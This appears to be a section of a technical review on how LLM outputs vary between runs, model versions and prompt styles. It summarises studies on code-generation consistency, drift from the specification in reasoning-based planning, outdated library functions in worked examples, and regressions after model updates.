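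Reasoning steps should make output less repeatable because they make answers longer, and longer answers have more chances to vary. If the chance of switching to a different word or symbol were, for illustration, 1 in 2,000 at each token, a 200-token answer would have about a 90% chance of staying the same and a 2,000-token answer about 37%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) supports the prediction that reasoning makes output vary more. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, reasoning models varied more than others, and the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost disappeared when the models used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A company that runs its own model can choose that setting, but a customer of a hosted model usually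 can't.

For code, the most useful measurements are old. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 Python problems five times and ran the programs on the same tests. They then counted the problems for which there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output:

| Task set | Problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
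|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

The count is strict, since five programs don't count as agreeing if even one differs. GPT-4 did little better at temperature 0, with 41.21% on CodeContests.

Ouyang and colleagues also varied the prompt. One version asked for chain-of-thought steps before the code, and another asked for code that was as concise as possible. These are the results on CodeContests at temperature 0:

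| Prompt | Test outputs on which all five programs agreed | Agreement between pairs of programs | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise code | 39% | 63% | 16% |
| Plain | 37% | 59% | 15% |
| Chain-of-thought | 28% | 50% | 19% |

With reasoning steps, the programs passed slightly more tests but were less consistent with each other. At temperature 1 the three prompts hardly differed, presumably because random word choice outweighed their effects. The lower consistency fits the Verilog tests, in which reasoning often lowered pass@1 and raised pass@10, a trade-off that suits only engineers whose tests can pick out a correct program.

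No study appears to have similarly tested few-shot prompting by generating the same programs repeatedly with and without solved examples and measuring how often they agree. The nearest evidence comes from the counting circuit of Pinckney and colleagues, on which Llama 3 70B always failed without an example, succeeded in 65% of attempts with one and always succeeded with two. The first example made the model correct more often but less consistent, since two attempts picked at random would have had the same outcome only a little over half the time.

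In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models each write three C++ programs per task for 851 competition tasks. For each model, the share of programs with memory or arithmetic errors at run time changed by at most 1.8 percentage points from one round to the next, but this average doesn't show whether the same tasks produced faulty programs each time. They also tried adding two solved examples to the prompt for 100 of the tasks and found no measurable change in errors or in tests passed. They generated only one program per model and task in that test, so agreement between runs is unknown.

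More recent measurements concern ordinary text. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent requests such as summaries, advice and short translations to two models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs:

| Model, temperature 0 | Same prompt repeated | Prompt slightly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 57% |
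| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 27% |

Perfectly stable output would score 5% with 20 runs and 3.3% with 30, so the Llama model was close to the minimum. It ran on the researcher's own hardware, one request at a time and with fixed settings, so varying batch sizes can't explain the small remaining variation. The measure counts any change of wording as a different answer, even if the meaning is the same. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. Nicholson didn't test solved examples or reasoning steps. The prompts asked for advice on vegetable gardens, and results for code may differ.

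### Harmless and harmful variation

Two programs can differ in their text and do the same thing. In the register from the first section, these three lines show the difference:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)  // correct
always @(posedge reset or posedge clk)  // same behaviour
always @(posedge clk)                   // synchronous: wrong
```

The order of events in a sensitivity list has no effect, so the second line is harmless. As with the vehicle programs, a similarity score can miss the difference that matters. This limits what we can learn from *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025), in which GPT-4 repaired 20 faulty programs repeatedly. Even at temperature 0, the average similarity between repairs was only 0.40 for a graph-search problem, compared with 0.91 for reversing a linked list.

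An example from insurance separates the two kinds of variation well. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) built a system that translates programs from R, a statistical language, into Python. One model analyses the R code, another translates it, and others compile the result, run prepared tests and write a report. The system translated each of two test programs ten times. Both programs estimate how much money an insurer must hold for future claims.

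All 20 final translations passed every test. They differed in variable names, structure and comments, but every number that should stay constant came out the same. In the simpler program, for example, the total reserve had to match the 15,316.34 that the R code produced. The second program also draws random samples, so part of its output should vary. For that part, the tests checked only the form and whether the values were sensible.

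Much of the consistency comes from the tests and the repair loop, which sends compilation errors and failed tests back to the translating model for up to five retries. Judging by the reported averages and ranges, two of the ten runs of the simpler program needed one retry, while at least half the runs of the harder program needed one or more, and one needed four. Without that loop, some of the variation would have been harmful. The translating model's prompt also states conventions, such as that R counts positions from 1 and Python from 0, but Hatzesberger and Nonneman didn't vary the prompt, so the effect of those rules is unknown. They add that a translation can pass the tests and still contain errors in parts that no test reaches. Even harmless differences create work in a regulated business, because an auditor who approved one version has to read the next one in full.

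### Drift from the specification

The specification drift that Collini and colleagues warned of can happen even at temperature 0, as an invented example shows. An engineer asks for an 8-bit register with an asynchronous reset, `rst`, that acts when the signal is low. The model writes this plan:

1. Store 8 bits and update them on the rising clock edge.
2. The reset is asynchronous, so it belongs in the sensitivity list.
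3. When `rst` is 1, set the output to zero.

The first two steps are right. The third replaces "low" with the more familiar convention, and the code carries it out faithfully:

```verilog
// What the plan led to
always @(posedge clk or posedge rst)
  if (rst) q <= 8'b0;
  else     q <= d;

// What the request needed
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst)
  if (!rst) q <= 8'b0;
  else      q <= d;
```

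In normal use `rst` stays high, so the first version holds the output at zero. It stores data only while the engineer wants it cleared. If the model checks the code against its plan, it finds no error, and tests written from the plan would pass. The fault can be found only by comparing the code with the original request. This is a reason to keep the request in the prompt when the model writes the code, as structured chain-of-thought does, instead of passing on only a rewritten version.

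Real cases look much the same. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on tasks from open-source Python projects. One task was to write a function that removes the path separator from the end of a string, but the description did not cover strings ending in two separators. The model's code removed both, turning `c//` into `c`, while the tests expected `c/`. Another task was to convert file paths into search patterns and leave existing patterns unchanged, with `pp:root/somedir` given as an example of an existing pattern. The model's plan counted a string as a pattern only if it contained `*`, `?` or `[`, so it would have altered that example.

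These two cases need different remedies. In the first, the model had to fill a gap in the request, so a clearer request or one more example would help. In the second, the plan contradicted information the model had been given. Of the causes of failure that Zhang and colleagues identified, roughly 30% were missing context, 24% unclear details, 24% requirements that the request only implied, and 14% conflicts with something it stated. Drift in the strict sense therefore makes up a minority of the causes, though an assumption made to fill a gap is just as harmful.

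A correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code either. Zhang and colleagues report that 18.5% of programs with correct reasoning were still wrong, though their counts give 56 out of 241, or 23.2%. Of the 210 working programs, 25 had faulty reasoning, so models sometimes recover from a bad step. Human annotators judged each plan and could see the test results, which may have made them more likely to fault the reasoning behind failed programs.

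The study had no comparison without reasoning, so it shows how a plan goes wrong but not whether planning causes more drift than it prevents. The best evidence on that question is the small test by Liu and colleagues, in which chain-of-thought roughly halved conflicts with the request but also reduced the number of working programs. Reasoning may therefore keep a model closer to the request overall while introducing errors of its own.

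### Drift over time

Worked examples in a prompt can become outdated when the libraries they use change. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has replaced its least-squares function twice. Version 1.2 deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and version 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A worked example written in 2020 with `torch.lstsq` would have steered a model away from `torch.gels`, but by mid-2021 it would have been teaching the model a deprecated function. An instruction to think step by step doesn't have this problem because it doesn't mention any functions.

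Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested how surrounding code affects whether models use outdated functions. They collected 145 outdated Python functions with their replacements and found 28,125 real programs that used one or the other. They cut each program off just before the call and had seven models continue it. The models' use of outdated functions differed significantly depending on whether the original program had used the outdated function or its replacement. A solved example that contains the call should steer a model at least as strongly. Newer models' training data will include more of these replacements, but not those introduced after the data was collected.

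They also tried two repairs. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model to use the new function didn't work well enough. Forcing the new name into the output and letting the model write the rest fixed more than 85% of cases for all the open models. Keeping outdated functions out of solved examples is easier, because the examples are programs. A team can run them after every library update, with warnings about outdated functions turned on, and rewrite those that fail.

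Model updates can undo a tuned prompt even if no library changes. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, ran four prompts on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. The task was to label online comments as toxic or not. Treating every move from an older to a newer model as a possible update gives ten updates on each of two datasets:

| Prompt | Updates that lowered accuracy | Accuracy range, Civil Comments | Accuracy range, GitHub discussions |
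|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 15 of 20 | 67.1–86.2% | 63.8–83.9% |
| Short instruction after the text | 12 of 20 | 51.8–81.4% | 67.2–87.4% |
| Detailed instruction | 11 of 20 | 73.3–93.8% | 64.4–86.8% |
| Short instruction and two examples | 9 of 20 | 73.3–93.3% | 65.5–81.6% |

Including examples in the prompt did not clearly make accuracy more consistent. The prompt with examples lost accuracy least often, but its accuracy still varied by 20 points on one dataset and 16 on the other, much like that of the other prompts. The best prompt also changed between models. On Civil Comments, the detailed instruction was the most accurate prompt with the first four models, but with the fifth it was 8.7 points less accurate than the prompt with examples.

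Newer models still show the problem, though its size varies a lot. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied prompts for judging whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, GPT-5 mini got 28.0% of the judgements wrong that GPT-4o mini had got right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got 2.3% wrong that Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right. A change of generation seems riskier than a minor update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which included code among its six benchmarks, found that an update can raise average accuracy and still break individual answers, and that no single signal predicts which ones. An old prompt may therefore fail on a particular task even if the new model has a better benchmark score.

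Hatzesberger and Nonneman advise retesting after any change and fixing the exact model version, which works only while the provider keeps that version available. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found that four of the eight hosted models in one evaluation had become unavailable within ten weeks. None of these update studies tested worked examples for specialised code, where the model and the library could both be updated in the same month.

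### Fixed formats and longer prompts

There is good evidence that examples keep the format consistent when the format is the difficulty, as in the translation tests where one example showed o1-mini the expected layout. But a model doesn't always reproduce a pattern in its prompt. Sarkar's task was mostly to copy out rules already marked in a prompt, and for 72% of model-prompt pairs, repeated runs didn't all return the same set of rules.

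The evidence that longer prompts make output less stable is mostly indirect. Ouyang and colleagues found that problems with longer descriptions led to more varied code and more errors, but longer descriptions often belong to harder problems. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) compared 12 prompts for a coding agent. The plain, example-based and chain-of-thought prompts each completed 10% of the tasks, while the "context rich" and "comprehensive" prompts each completed 4%. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the gap is three tasks, and the two lower-scoring prompts passed more of the individual tests than the plain one (22.7% against 19.3%). Repeated runs of one agent differed by one task.

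Wording can matter as well as length. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), one type of instruction multiplied the agents' resource use by 3.0 in a concise form and by 6.7 in a verbose one. The agents' success varied much less, with repeated runs agreeing in 81–97% of cases. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) reworded programming requests without changing their meaning and found that, among 14 models, the more accurate ones were not significantly less stable. Engineers choosing a model therefore have to measure stability separately from accuracy.

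*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked individual requirements, such as whether an answer is easy to skim, through several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. This favours stating requirements, in a sentence or an example. But as the prompt stated more requirements, the models met a smaller share of them, and the drop was larger for the smaller models.
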